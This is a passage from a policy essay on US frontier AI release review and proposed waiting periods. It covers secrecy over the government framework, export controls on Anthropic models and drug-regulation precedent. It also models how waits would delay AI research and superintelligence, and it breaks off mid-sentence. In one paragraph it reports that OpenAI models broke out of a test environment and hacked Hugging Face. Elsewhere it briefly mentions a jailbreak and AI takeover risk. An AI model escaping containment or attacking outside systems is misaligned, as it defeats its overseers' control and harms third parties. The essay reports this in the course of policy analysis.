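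Some critics think the process puts open-source developers at a disadvantage despite this exemption. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that smaller and open-source companies were generally left out of the talks. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the secrecy helps the large companies that have read the rules. A small developer planning a closed model can't prepare for terms it hasn't seen. The choice of trusted partners also matters commercially, because a business with early access can build products on a model before its competitors can. The law firm Fenwick notes in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that the criteria for becoming a partner are still undefined.

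On 9 September, 28 organisations sent Trump a letter asking him to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the letter, whose signatories ranged from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. They accepted that the government might have to withhold some portions for security or confidentiality, but they wanted the standards, structure and operational details made public, partly so that Congress could use them to write a law.

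Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). Later that month the government released 132 pages of records, which *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) described as only "very partly" revealing. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found in response to a narrowed request, despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) and The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* both report the refusal. The framework remained unpublished in early November, and no later publication is known.

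The government's list of the withheld records includes the framework, which is seven pages long and dated 31 July. The government cited a draft executive order of 24 May, which it also withheld, as the legal authority for the framework. The other 28 records are messages to AI companies that identify trusted partners "cleared" for early access to a covered model. They were sent between 25 June and 17 September, an average of one every three days. The first was sent more than a month before the framework was finished, so the government was evidently approving companies' partners while the rules for doing so were still in draft.

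### Pressure from outside the framework

The government had begun to influence releases before the order. In the spring, Anthropic wanted to give another 70 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which about 50 already had. The White House opposed the plan, citing national security and doubts that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both the existing users and the government. The second objection shows that the government was a customer as well as a reviewer, and so had its own interest in who else got the model.

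In June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the government went much further and imposed the export controls that the Third Way memo criticises. Forlini reports that they covered both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 and effectively took them off the market. Officials then worked with Anthropic to strengthen security before the models became available again. This suggests that security improved before the government lifted the controls, but without a public explanation, outsiders cannot tell whether it improved enough to justify imposing the controls or lifting them.

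The order did not prevent this. Its ban on compulsory licensing covers only what its section on frontier models authorises, and a later section preserves departments' existing authority under other laws. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce against the government in court, so a developer that thought the voluntary review had become compulsory would need to challenge it under some other law.

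OpenAI then waited for the administration's approval before releasing GPT-5.6 widely. Forlini dates the public release to 9 July and writes that officials worked closely with OpenAI beforehand. Later that month, Google announced that it had given the government access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. Neither case involved a known order or threat, but both companies had just seen the government take a competitor's models off the market.

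Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system. A legal commentary on Mondaq more cautiously expects that participation may become nearly compulsory in practice, because a company that stays out risks damage to its reputation and closer national security scrutiny. Protect Democracy argues that the executive branch is choosing which companies may release products and which customers may have them. As a party to the lawsuit, it has reason to put the point strongly, but the messages about cleared partners fit at least the claim about customers.

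Whether the review is voluntary depends on what would happen to a company that refused it, and no frontier developer is known to have refused. Companies may find the review useful, or they may be afraid of the consequences of refusing. Taking part also does not guarantee that a company will avoid restrictions. Government testers had evaluated Anthropic's model before other officials restricted it.

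Participation seems formally voluntary, but the release decision only partly so. The government has some power to stop a release, and no published standard or deadline governs its use. This loses much of what makes voluntary review attractive. A developer that fears export controls has a reason to hide bad news from the testers, just as it might under a licensing regime. Unlike a good licensing regime, the current arrangement gives the developer no clear way to appeal and the public no explanation of the government's decisions.

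Defenders could reasonably reply that the controls were an emergency measure, and that a government has to keep some emergency power under any scheme. But Congress could specify in advance when officials may use that power and how long they have to justify it, without making every developer wait.

### Whether companies keep their promises

A voluntary scheme also depends on companies giving notice when they have said they will. There is little direct evidence about notice to governments, but a November 2026 study of a similar practice found that two AI providers gave less notice before shutting down models than their own policies stated.

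Shutting down a model differs from releasing one. The notice gives customers time to move to another model, and too little notice mostly causes inconvenience. The finding is discouraging in one way, because the provider sets the date and has no competitive reason to retire an old model early. If companies miss such an easy deadline, they may also miss one when meeting it would mean losing a lead over a competitor. But a company may take more care with a promise to the NSA than with a line in its customer policy. Two providers are also too few to show how often companies break such promises.

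There are examples on the other side. Z.ai announced a two-week wait for GLM-5.3 in August and does not seem to have published the weights early. Anthropic has delayed pretraining, somewhat to its own disadvantage. But neither company had to keep waiting after a rival launched something better. A voluntary promise is most useful in that situation, and there is hardly any evidence about it so far.

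### Who counts as an outsider

Outside review is supposed to bring in someone who does not share the developer's interests. A government agency partly fits, because it doesn't need the model to sell well. It also knows about threats that a company may not. But the NSA also gathers foreign intelligence, and a model that finds new ways into computers is useful for that work. The agency may sometimes prefer to keep a software flaw for its own use, even when users would be safer if it were fixed. The clearinghouse should help, provided the agency passes on the flaws it finds.

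The order gives the Commerce Department a smaller role. The department helps design the framework, but the order does not name it among those the NSA must consult when deciding which models count. CAISI, which is part of the department, shares information about models' capabilities with the public. In June, Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported a directive reining in CAISI. Moving the work towards the NSA may give the testers better knowledge of real attacks, but fewer people can check their conclusions. Axios reports that various administration officials, rather than a single office, will take part in the review, so it may also be hard to tell who made a decision.

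Foreign testers could provide a second outside review. The US government has reportedly asked companies to let American testers see new models before the UK's AI Security Institute does. The order's wording also suggests that American testers would go first, since the government's 30 days come before the release to "other trusted partners". However, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that nobody knew whether foreign governments could be partners. American officials may reasonably want to limit the number of places where someone could steal an unreleased model, and to be the first to learn of a threat to American systems.

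But if going first delays the British testers by a month, a serious flaw is less likely to be found in that month. In the earlier example, one team has a 63% chance of finding a serious flaw in 30 days, while two equally good teams working independently at the same time would have an 86% chance. The gain would be smaller in practice because real teams overlap in their methods. CAISI and the British institute have already shown with Kimi K3 that they can work on the same model at once.

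The government has good reasons for some of its secrecy. If it published the NSA's benchmark, a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold. Thieves could use a list of trusted partners to work out where to look for access to unreleased models, and the government argues that publishing it would also expose companies' confidential customer lists. Flaws in other people's software have to stay secret until someone fixes them.

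These reasons are weaker for the framework itself. In August a White House official told Axios that the government did not have to "broadcast" material to everyone just because it was unclassified. In October the government withheld the whole framework, partly under the exemption for national security secrets, which protects classified information. Some of the framework may be properly classified, such as the rules for storing a model safely, but that is harder to believe of every sentence about how a company applies, who decides and whether anyone can object.

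The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the public should have evidence it can verify rather than having to rely on faith in institutions. The government could provide some of this evidence without revealing test questions. Each year it could publish how many models it had reviewed, how many days each review took, and how often a developer changed or delayed a model because of what the testers found. The last figure would show what share of serious findings developers act on, which nobody outside the process can currently estimate.

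## The case against compulsory delay, and what delay costs

David Sacks, the White House's AI czar until March 2026, has made most of the objections to compulsory delay. In August he called the idea of an AI regulator "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, reports that Sacks expected models to wait in long queues for approval while China carried on without the same constraints.

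### Who can afford to wait

Regulatory capture happens when a company shapes its industry's rules to suit itself, often by keeping competitors out. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) reported that Sacks accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". According to the conservative site MRC Free Speech America (2026), he later accepted that the company's motives might be ideological, but still expected its proposals to create barriers that new entrants could not overcome. This version of the charge is harder to answer because it could be true even if Amodei is sincere.

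Suppose a law made every developer wait 90 days before selling a new frontier model. Kahn reports that Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August. At that rate, it would take in about $16 billion from its existing models during the wait. A start-up with no other model to sell would take in nothing. If it spent $2 million a day on staff and computers, the wait would cost it $180 million, and it would have to raise that money from investors who did not yet know whether the regulator would allow the sale. Customers who might have switched to the start-up would still be paying Anthropic. Doescher (2026) argues in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* that the company needs this kind of protection unless its revenue keeps accelerating.

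Amodei answers that the rules he supports exempt small companies. In an August post archived by The Code, he said California's SB 53 exempts companies below $500 million, and he pointed to his proposals for government testing, which would be stricter for frontier models than for weaker ones. Kahn adds that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. The comparison is limited, because opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model.

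An exemption for companies below a revenue threshold would cover a new company that used a few billion dollars from investors to train a dangerous model before it had any revenue. A threshold based on capability would catch that company, but just as it became a serious competitor. It is hard to see how a rule could avoid both problems.

The capture objection mostly doesn't apply to Amodei's waiting period, because a start-up could still sell its model on the first day. The leading company would probably lose the most, since it has the best model to do research with. The objection is much stronger against a long wait before release.

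### Rivals abroad

After the government intervened over Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 in June, Sacks warned that the country was departing from a strategy of winning the AI race through innovation. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) cites two security evaluations in which Chinese systems had caught up with the best American models on cybersecurity. Several of the most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models, were also Chinese. A customer who cannot get a new American model can therefore switch to a Chinese one almost immediately.

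Amodei accepts part of this argument. In his November essay, he rejects a full pause partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. If Chinese companies kept up their present pace, the two-month delay in Lifland's modelling, or the 126 days that Gould and Bostock calculate, would use up between a sixth and two thirds of the 6- to 12-month lead that Amodei credits American companies with.

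The AI Futures Project argues that they might not keep it up, since they learn partly from American models. Amodei also wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips and foreign data centres, and to crack down on distillation (training a model on another model's answers). Reason magazine calls his wider plan for coordination with China naive and quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, on the "realpolitik of global technological control". Amodei admits that it would be difficult to verify that neither country had secret models.

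Kahn notes that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content. So Beijing will regulate AI when it sees a reason to, but the labelling rules are weak evidence that China would match a waiting period, because they do not slow research.

Waiting can also help a company keep its lead if it uses the time to improve security. Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run partly to protect its weights better. If a company skips such work, the rival it is racing may steal its model.

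Once a foreign company has published an equally capable open model, delaying an American one protects hardly anyone, so a regulator needs a way to end a waiting period early.

### What users lose

Amodei has described the harm of slow progress as clearly as opponents of regulation have. He wrote in September that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. About 60 million people die each year. If AI eventually prevents a tenth of those deaths, reaching that point two months later would mean about a million more deaths, and a delay of 126 days would mean about two million.

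This objection greatly increases the loss from each day of waiting in the earlier formula for the best length of wait. But it also increases the possible harm from AI, because anyone who expects AI to be that powerful should also expect its failures to be serious. With about eight billion people alive, a delay that leads to a million deaths is worth it if it lowers the chance of human extinction by more than 1 in 8,000. People who put the chance of extinction at several per cent will think a wait could easily achieve this, while those who think it is practically zero will not. No data on delays will settle their disagreement.

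The figure of a million is probably too high. New treatments spend years in clinical trials, so a model that arrives two months later need not delay a cure by two months. Under Amodei's wait, biologists could also use a new model from the start, although they would get its successor later. For most users of a hosted model, the daily loss from a wait before release is smaller, because they can keep using the previous model, which is a little worse.

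### When word gets out

Giving notice means sharing confidential information, which may then leak. This happened in October 2026 with PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use. Security researchers had reported two critical flaws in it after audits with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026), and news of the flaws leaked early. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites because many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit the flaws before they were repaired. PHP's maintainers released emergency fixes on 21 October. Five days later, attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass attacks.

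A notice about a new AI model could contain a secret, such as a list of flaws the model has found in other people's software. The risk of a leak grows with the number of recipients and the length of the wait. If 20 organisations know the secret and each has a 1% chance of leaking it in any month, the chance of at least one leak is 18% over 30 days and 45% over 90.

Most of this risk comes from what the notice contains and who receives it. A developer can tell an agency that a model finds serious flaws but give the details only to the people who can repair them. Testers can work on the developer's machines so that the weights don't leave the building. Releasing the model immediately would not keep the flaws secret for long either, since anyone with access could use it to find them again.

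A rigid waiting period could do harm after a leak. If attackers already know about a flaw on day 20, a rule that keeps the model from defenders until day 90 helps the attackers. This is another reason to let someone end the wait early.

### Slowing down without a law

When Amodei called for a slower pace in September, Sacks replied that the companies were the frontier and could simply agree not to build superintelligence. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks told them to stop asking for antitrust exemptions "so you can form a cartel" and for an approval process that would replace product liability. Karpf (2026), a critic on the other side, makes a similar point in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noting that Amodei was very worried about AI but not worried enough to delay Anthropic's public share sale.

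Companies can slow down alone. After OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks. Some of its largest runs were still on hold in mid-August, according to Kahn. Anthropic has postponed its next run. But these pauses lasted weeks, and each company had a problem of its own to fix, so they don't show whether a company would hold back for months while a rival overtook it.

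Slowing down together is legally riskier. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports on an antitrust suit, filed within days of Sacks's remarks, which alleges that the four companies coordinated a slowdown, possibly at the expense of their paying subscribers. Whatever its merits, the suit shows that an agreement of the kind Sacks recommended can lead to litigation. A law that made every company wait would remove the need for such an agreement.

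Sacks and Karpf would both rather rely on product liability, which lets people sue for the harm a product does. Karpf thinks Anthropic's proposals all favour Anthropic. He wants penalties harsh enough to frighten the companies into slowing down, and he compares the evaluators they invite in to Arthur Andersen, the auditor in the Enron fraud. The European Union is about to try a similar approach. Constantin reports that from 9 December it will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, which means that an injured person need not prove that the maker was careless.

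Liability does not force companies to wait, and it costs careful ones very little. But the threat of a lawsuit does not deter a company from taking a small risk of causing far more damage than it could pay for, and people propose waiting periods to prevent that kind of damage. Liability can also be combined with a waiting period, as Amodei proposes.

### How often regulation has held up models

The best data on delayed models come from Europe. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It records whether each model reached the EU and the UK later than the United States, or never, and gives the most likely reason, judged from public sources.

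| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Releases delayed or withheld, all four companies | 11% | 7% |
| Releases delayed or withheld, Meta | about 26% | about 15% |
| Delay in getting the highest-ranked model of the time | 71 days, for one model's web app | None |
| Public models delayed or withheld, January to May 2026 | None | None |

The researchers found 68 cases, apparently counting the EU and the UK separately. They tentatively blamed regulation for 56, or 82%. Nine others had another main cause, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for local languages. If regulation caused the same share of cases in both places, it delayed or blocked about 9% of releases in the EU and nearly 6% in the UK.

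Sacks is right that regulation can keep models from the public. But most of the delays came from data protection law, especially over training on personal data, and neither the EU nor the UK had imposed a fixed waiting period. GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed a release, although the Act's rules for general-purpose models became enforceable only in August 2026, after the study period. The EU and the UK have broadly similar data protection laws, but the EU had more delays, which GovAI attributes to more aggressive enforcement and to regulators who took longer to clarify how the law applied.

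The 71-day delay, about as long as the wait Amodei proposes, affected only access to Claude 3 Opus through Anthropic's web app. European developers could build on the model from the day it came out in the United States. Europeans without a developer account had to use something slightly worse for ten weeks, which was a real but modest loss.

The study counts releases without valuing them, so a delayed minor update is treated the same as a delayed flagship. It also compares Europe with the United States. An American waiting period before release would probably delay a model everywhere at once, so this kind of comparison would show no delay.

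### What drug regulation shows

Economists have studied delay in medicine for far longer than in AI. Under a 1938 American law, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), unless the agency objected or extended the waiting period. In 1962 Congress reversed this default, so that a drug stayed off the market until the FDA approved it, and also required companies to prove that their drugs worked.

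Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that the number of new drugs fell from about 40 a year to about 16 after the 1962 law. He used the pattern before 1962 to predict how many would have appeared without the law, and attributed most of the fall to it. He estimated that consumers lost as much as they would have from a 5 to 10% tax on their medicines.

Later researchers doubted that the law explained so much. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) compared the United States with Britain, which had not passed the same law. Research had become less productive in Britain too, so part of the American decline must have had other causes. But the American decline was steeper, and the three researchers still attributed a good deal of it to regulation. Thomas (1990), in *Regulation and Firm Size*, found that small companies' research suffered badly, while the largest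 companies lost little and gained sales because they had less competition. This is better evidence for Sacks's worry about entrants than any yet available on AI.

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for reviewers, in return for target dates for its decisions. The median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 in 2001, according to the Government Accountability Office. Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that earlier access to drugs saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. They estimated that at most about 56,000 years were lost to drugs approved in this period and later withdrawn as unsafe.

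The FDA's deadlines for reviewing drugs seem to have done some harm. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) reported that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were several times as likely to be withdrawn later for safety reasons as drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed their data. If the finding is right, reviewers short of time may approve a product to meet the deadline, which could also happen at an AI agency. This is a reason to pay for enough testers before setting a deadline.

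The comparison with drugs can overstate the harm of a 90-day wait, because much of the loss Peltzman estimated came from years of extra trials. It can also understate the harm, because a frontier model may lead the field for only six months, and a 90-day wait before release would then take up half that time. A drug can earn money under patent for a decade or more, so 90 days is at most 2 or 3% of that period. A short wait can therefore cost an AI company more, relative to what its product earns, than a much longer wait costs a drug company. This matters less to users if other companies delay their models too.

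### Publishing weights and the First Amendment

In American law, a prior restraint is a government measure that stops speech before it happens instead of punishing it afterwards. Courts presume that such measures violate the First Amendment. A developer that wants to publish a model's weights could argue that a file of numbers is a publication like any other, and that requiring the developer to wait 60 days restrains speech even if the government never objects.

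The leading case on official review before publication is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Maryland required cinemas to submit films to a board of censors. Ronald Freedman showed one without doing so, and the state convicted him although it conceded that the board would have approved the film. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction but allowed advance review under certain conditions. The censor must go to court and prove that the film is unprotected speech. Before the court rules, the state may hold up the film only for a short, specified time, and the court must decide promptly.

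In *United States v. Thirty-Seven Photographs* (1971), the Supreme Court turned these conditions into deadlines for cases in which customs officers seized imported pictures as obscene. The officers had 14 days to go to court, and the court had 60 days to decide. A 60- to 90-day wait with no judge involved looks long by comparison. A developer would have a stronger complaint against an agency that could leave an application unanswered indefinitely, and a weaker one if the step went ahead by default unless the agency persuaded a judge to extend the wait. Developers who most fear a slow regulator would also want that default.

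Whether *Freedman* applies to weights depends on whether weights are speech. The nearest precedent concerns encryption. In the 1990s the government treated strong encryption as a munition, and Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, needed a licence to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. A district court held in 1996 that the program's source code, the text that programmers write and read, was speech. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states agreed, two to one, and found that the licensing rules lacked the safeguards *Freedman* requires. The full appeals court then withdrew the decision to rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules, and the courts never settled the question.

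Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. Programmers write source code partly to explain ideas to other programmers, but nobody writes weights and hardly anyone can read them. Weights seem closer to object code, the version of a program that instructs a machine. By Mark and Scher's account, the appeals court did not treat object code as speech.

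Publishers of open models can fairly answer that researchers study weights to learn how models work, and that publishing altered weights is one way they share results. But even code that counts as speech gets less protection for what it does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court upheld a ban on publishing a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the ban targeted the program's function and not any message. In a 2002 case about rallies in Chicago's parks, the Supreme Court also held that ordinary permit rules that ignore content need not meet all the *Freedman* conditions. Courts might uphold a waiting period that applied only to models with dangerous hacking abilities on similar grounds.

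Mark and Scher expect courts to allow an approval requirement even if model weights count as speech. They start from the premise that restricting dangerous releases is in the public interest, and Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence. Even so, they acknowledge that Congress would have to pass a new statute and that ordinary administrative procedure may be too slow for AI. They expect a plan to classify AI research to face much more difficulty, because the government would be restraining the publication of ideas.

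No court has decided whether model weights are speech, or whether a fixed wait before publishing them is a prior restraint. If it is, nobody knows how long a wait courts would allow. Amodei's proposal hardly raises these questions, because a company that uses a model to develop its successor is not publishing anything.

### The wait, and not knowing how long it will be

On 12 June the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable and Mythos, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026). Amazon had reported the jailbreak. The government had lifted the export controls by 1 July, according to Crilly's *Security expert* (2026). The interruption lasted less than three weeks, shorter than the wait in the proposed Secure AI Act.

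The intervention alarmed people far more than its length would suggest. The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky told Axios that such intervention was "hugely bearish" for investors, who might value AI companies less if the government could delay their best products. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, said he supported clear regulation but found it hard to build with "a moving target". In Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026), the Democratic congressman Josh Gottheimer complained of confusion over the White House's vetting process. The British government began to study what losing access to American models would do to its economy, Kahn reports. Some of this alarm arose because the government took away models that customers were already using, which a wait before release would not do.

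Unpredictable waits do harm even when the average wait stays the same. Suppose one regulator always takes 30 days, while another takes 10 days in nine cases out of ten and 210 days in the tenth, which also averages 30. A start-up with enough cash for 90 days always survives the first regulator's review, but runs out of money one time in ten under the second. A company with Anthropic's income survives both. Much of what Sacks says about moats therefore applies more strongly to unpredictable review than to a fixed wait.

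| Cost | Where it comes from | Who bears most of it |
|---|---|---|
| Later access to a better model | The wait itself | Users, including foreign ones |
| Spending while the product earns nothing | The wait itself | New companies with a single model |
| A smaller lead over foreign rivals | The wait itself, if rivals do not wait | The developer, and the country if the lead matters for security |
| Extra cash held in case of a long review | Uncertainty | New companies and their investors |
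| Missed launch dates and broken contracts | Mostly uncertainty | The developer's business customers |
| Models never offered in a market | Mostly uncertainty about what the law requires | Users in that market |

GovAI's figures fit this division. Delays in Europe became rarer, and the researchers suggest this may be partly because regulators had clarified how data protection law applied. Companies had also become better at complying.

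A law with a fixed waiting period would remove much of the uncertainty about what waiting costs, but it would remove less if the agency could extend the period whenever it liked. A regulator that finds something alarming on day 59 needs more time, and Amodei's proposal allows for that. But a start-up would have to keep enough cash in reserve for the longest wait the agency could impose, even if the agency never imposed it. A limit on extensions, with a judge's approval required for anything longer, would reduce that cost and bring the rule closer to what *Freedman* requires.

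## The case that waiting periods are too weak

David Sacks and other opponents of compulsory delay think a 60- to 90-day wait would do too much harm. Other critics want AI development to slow down and think the wait would have little effect, though most of them would still accept it. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, calls Amodei's waiting period a good first step but recommends a longer one. The main weakness, as Gould and Bostock explain, is that a company barred from using its newest model for research carries on with the previous one, which is only slightly worse.

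### How much AI already speeds up AI research

A few weeks' delay matters more if AI research is moving quickly, and in November METR produced the best evidence of its speed. Over 11 weeks between August and October 2026, a small METR team studied Anthropic's internal results for released and unreleased models, the computing power it used for training, its staffing and its employee surveys. The team also interviewed about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

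The twofold speed-up that METR found is relative to the period from March 2024 to October 2025, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to help from AI. On a multiplicative scale, 80% of a doubling is a speed-up of about 1.7 times from AI alone.

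The research work itself must have sped up by more than that, because AI assistance doesn't give a company more chips. *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* (Linch, 2026) cites METR researcher Ajeya Cotra's estimate that the work now goes about ten times as fast. Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure, 12 times, in surveys, though people may overestimate how much a tool helps them.

The central estimate in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is quite uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the researchers analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if they include other companies' models. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, because it could have helped other developers. Outsiders therefore have to take the estimate partly on trust.

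### Why the waits do not add up

Suppose each AI model builds the next, and each new model requires 120 units of work. Model A does one unit a day, and each successor works twice as fast as the last. Without waiting periods, models B, C, D and E take 120, 60, 30 and 15 days to build, a total of 225 days.

Now suppose the company must wait 60 days before using each new model for research. B is ready on day 120, but until day 180 the company has to keep using A, which does half the work on C. B does the other half in 30 days, so C is ready on day 210. B then does all the work on D, which takes until day 270. The company can start using C that day, and C does all the work on E by day 300.

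The delay is 75 days. If research had stopped completely during the waits for B, C and D, the delay would have been 180 days. (A wait for E would come too late to matter.)

If a new model works r times as fast as the old one, a wait of W days delays research by W(1 - 1/r) days, as long as the wait ends before the next model is finished. A 60-day wait causes a 30-day delay if each model is twice as fast as the last, but only a 10-day delay if each is 20% faster. The delay is therefore small when AI contributes little to research and grows as it contributes more. This is useful in a law that Congress would have to write before anyone knows how strong recursive self-improvement will be.

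The delay also grows as the chain gets longer:

| Wait before each model may do research | Delay to the fourth successor | Delay to the eighth successor |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 21 days | 40 days |
| 60 days | 75 days | 128 days |
| 90 days | 105 days | 173 days |
| 180 days | 165 days | 278 days |

The fifth to eighth successors would all arrive within about 14 days of the fourth with no wait, but would take more than 67 days with a 60-day wait. In theory, a company with no wait could build any number of models within 240 days, since each takes half as long as the last. A 60-day wait makes this impossible because each model must be at least 60 days old before it can help build another. Amodei's comparison with a control rod seems fair in this respect, even though the early delays are small.

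A count of days also leaves out who gets to use the new models first. Under Anthropic's version of the rule, safety researchers may start using each new model at once. In the example with a 60-day wait, they would have a model twice as fast as the other researchers' for 150 of the 180 days between B's completion and E's. If AI helps safety research as much as it helps other AI research, this head start could be worth more than the delay.

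### What the modelling predicts

In early December 2026, two analyses estimated the effect of real waiting periods. Lifland used the AI Futures Project's modelling of how progress accelerates as AI takes over research. He assumed that a 60- to 90-day wait began in January 2027 and applied to every incremental improvement in a model. He calls this assumption generous, and Amodei's rule would cover only models with "significantly greater capabilities".

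Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's latest forecasting model to estimate how much waits of 60 and 14 days would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They assumed that research continues during each wait with the best AI model already in use.

| Wait | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
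|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |

The figures differ mainly because they measure delays to different events. A later event is delayed more because more waiting periods come before it, as with the eighth successor in the invented example. The two analyses are consistent, but their agreement is not independent confirmation because they rest on the same modelling.

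Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next pretraining run slows progress considerably less than the 14-day wait would if applied to every new model. In Lifland's modelling, a six-week delay to pretraining pushes back dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, a figure he considers slightly too low. Research continues during the delay, so the company can use what it learns in the later run. The postponement had purposes other than slowing progress.

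Gould and Bostock compare their result with Amodei's statement in September that "even an extra year or two" before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. The 126-day delay they calculate for a 60-day wait is about a third of a year. If delay grew in proportion to the wait, a year's delay would require a wait of about 174 days. The wait would probably have to be longer, because the ratio of delay to wait falls from 2.6 at 14 days to 2.1 at 60. An agency with the discretion Amodei proposes could extend the waiting period that far, but the initial 60 to 90 days would be too short.

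### How the figures could be wrong

Lifland's estimates are medians of wide distributions, so much shorter and much longer delays are plausible. The estimates depend partly on when AI takes over research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect AI to be able to replace a company's human researchers in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Before METR's assessment, even the most bullish of them gave this only a 50% chance before 2029. They warn that their modelling may contain errors, but doubt that these would change the broad conclusions.

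A small change in assumptions can move forecast dates a lot. In *AI Takeoff*, the forecaster ronbodkin (2026) adapted the AI Futures model so that AI improves only slowly at judging whether good test results will hold up in real use. Feedback on that skill is slow and hard to measure, so AI may learn it later than skills with clear answers. The adapted model predicts that nearly all white-collar work will be automated in February 2029, or in June 2027 with the AI Futures Project's faster rate of improvement. If the slower version is right, each new model speeds up research less, and each wait probably delays progress less.

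Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that if AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had good reason to give them more computing power to test their ideas. Counting that extra computing power lowers AI's direct share of the acceleration from METR's 80% to less than half. Forbidding the newest model would then slow research less than the modelling suggests, and limiting computing power would slow it more.

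If a rule requires a wait only for significant improvements, a company that makes many small ones may never have to wait. A regulator could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed a wait, rather than with the one immediately before it.

### How much time is enough

Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He thinks Amodei's proposals would slow the car to about 85, when the driver ought to stop. To estimate the delay from Amodei's 14-day commitment, he assumes that Anthropic will build six more generations of Claude before it can no longer stop its AI, and that all progress halts for 14 days with each one. The delay would then total 84 days, and he suspects that six generations is too many.

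The modelling is even less favourable to Amodei. In it, a 14-day wait delays events by only about two to five weeks, depending on the event, because research continues during the waits. But the car comparison is imperfect, because a company that stops, unlike a driver who stops before the canyon, is still exposed to whatever its competitors build. Häggström argues that anyone on track to destroy the world should unconditionally take every chance to delay its destruction. Amodei could accept this principle and still deny that stopping alone would delay it.

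Lifland disagrees with Amodei mainly about how long the safety work would take. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland thinks that would take many years of slower development, because researchers are more than a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks even a very long domestic wait could not be enough without an international agreement.

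If Lifland is right, a delay of a few months is useful mainly as time to arrange something stronger, whereas Amodei's view implies that a few months of safety research with the newest models could make a substantial difference on their own. This disagreement is harder to settle than the length of the delay because nobody can yet measure how much alignment work remains.

### Limits on research computing power

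The AI Futures Project prefers to limit the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe a company that uses 64% of its computing power for capabilities research and 19% for serving customers. They estimate that capping the research share at 15% from January 2027 would delay the rapid takeoff they expect, adding about a year before it begins. Most of the freed computing power would go to customers and safety work. They think a year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to set up a more durable policy.

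Tadepalli uses a formula by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that gives a rough idea of why a cap might work. In it, software progress is proportional to

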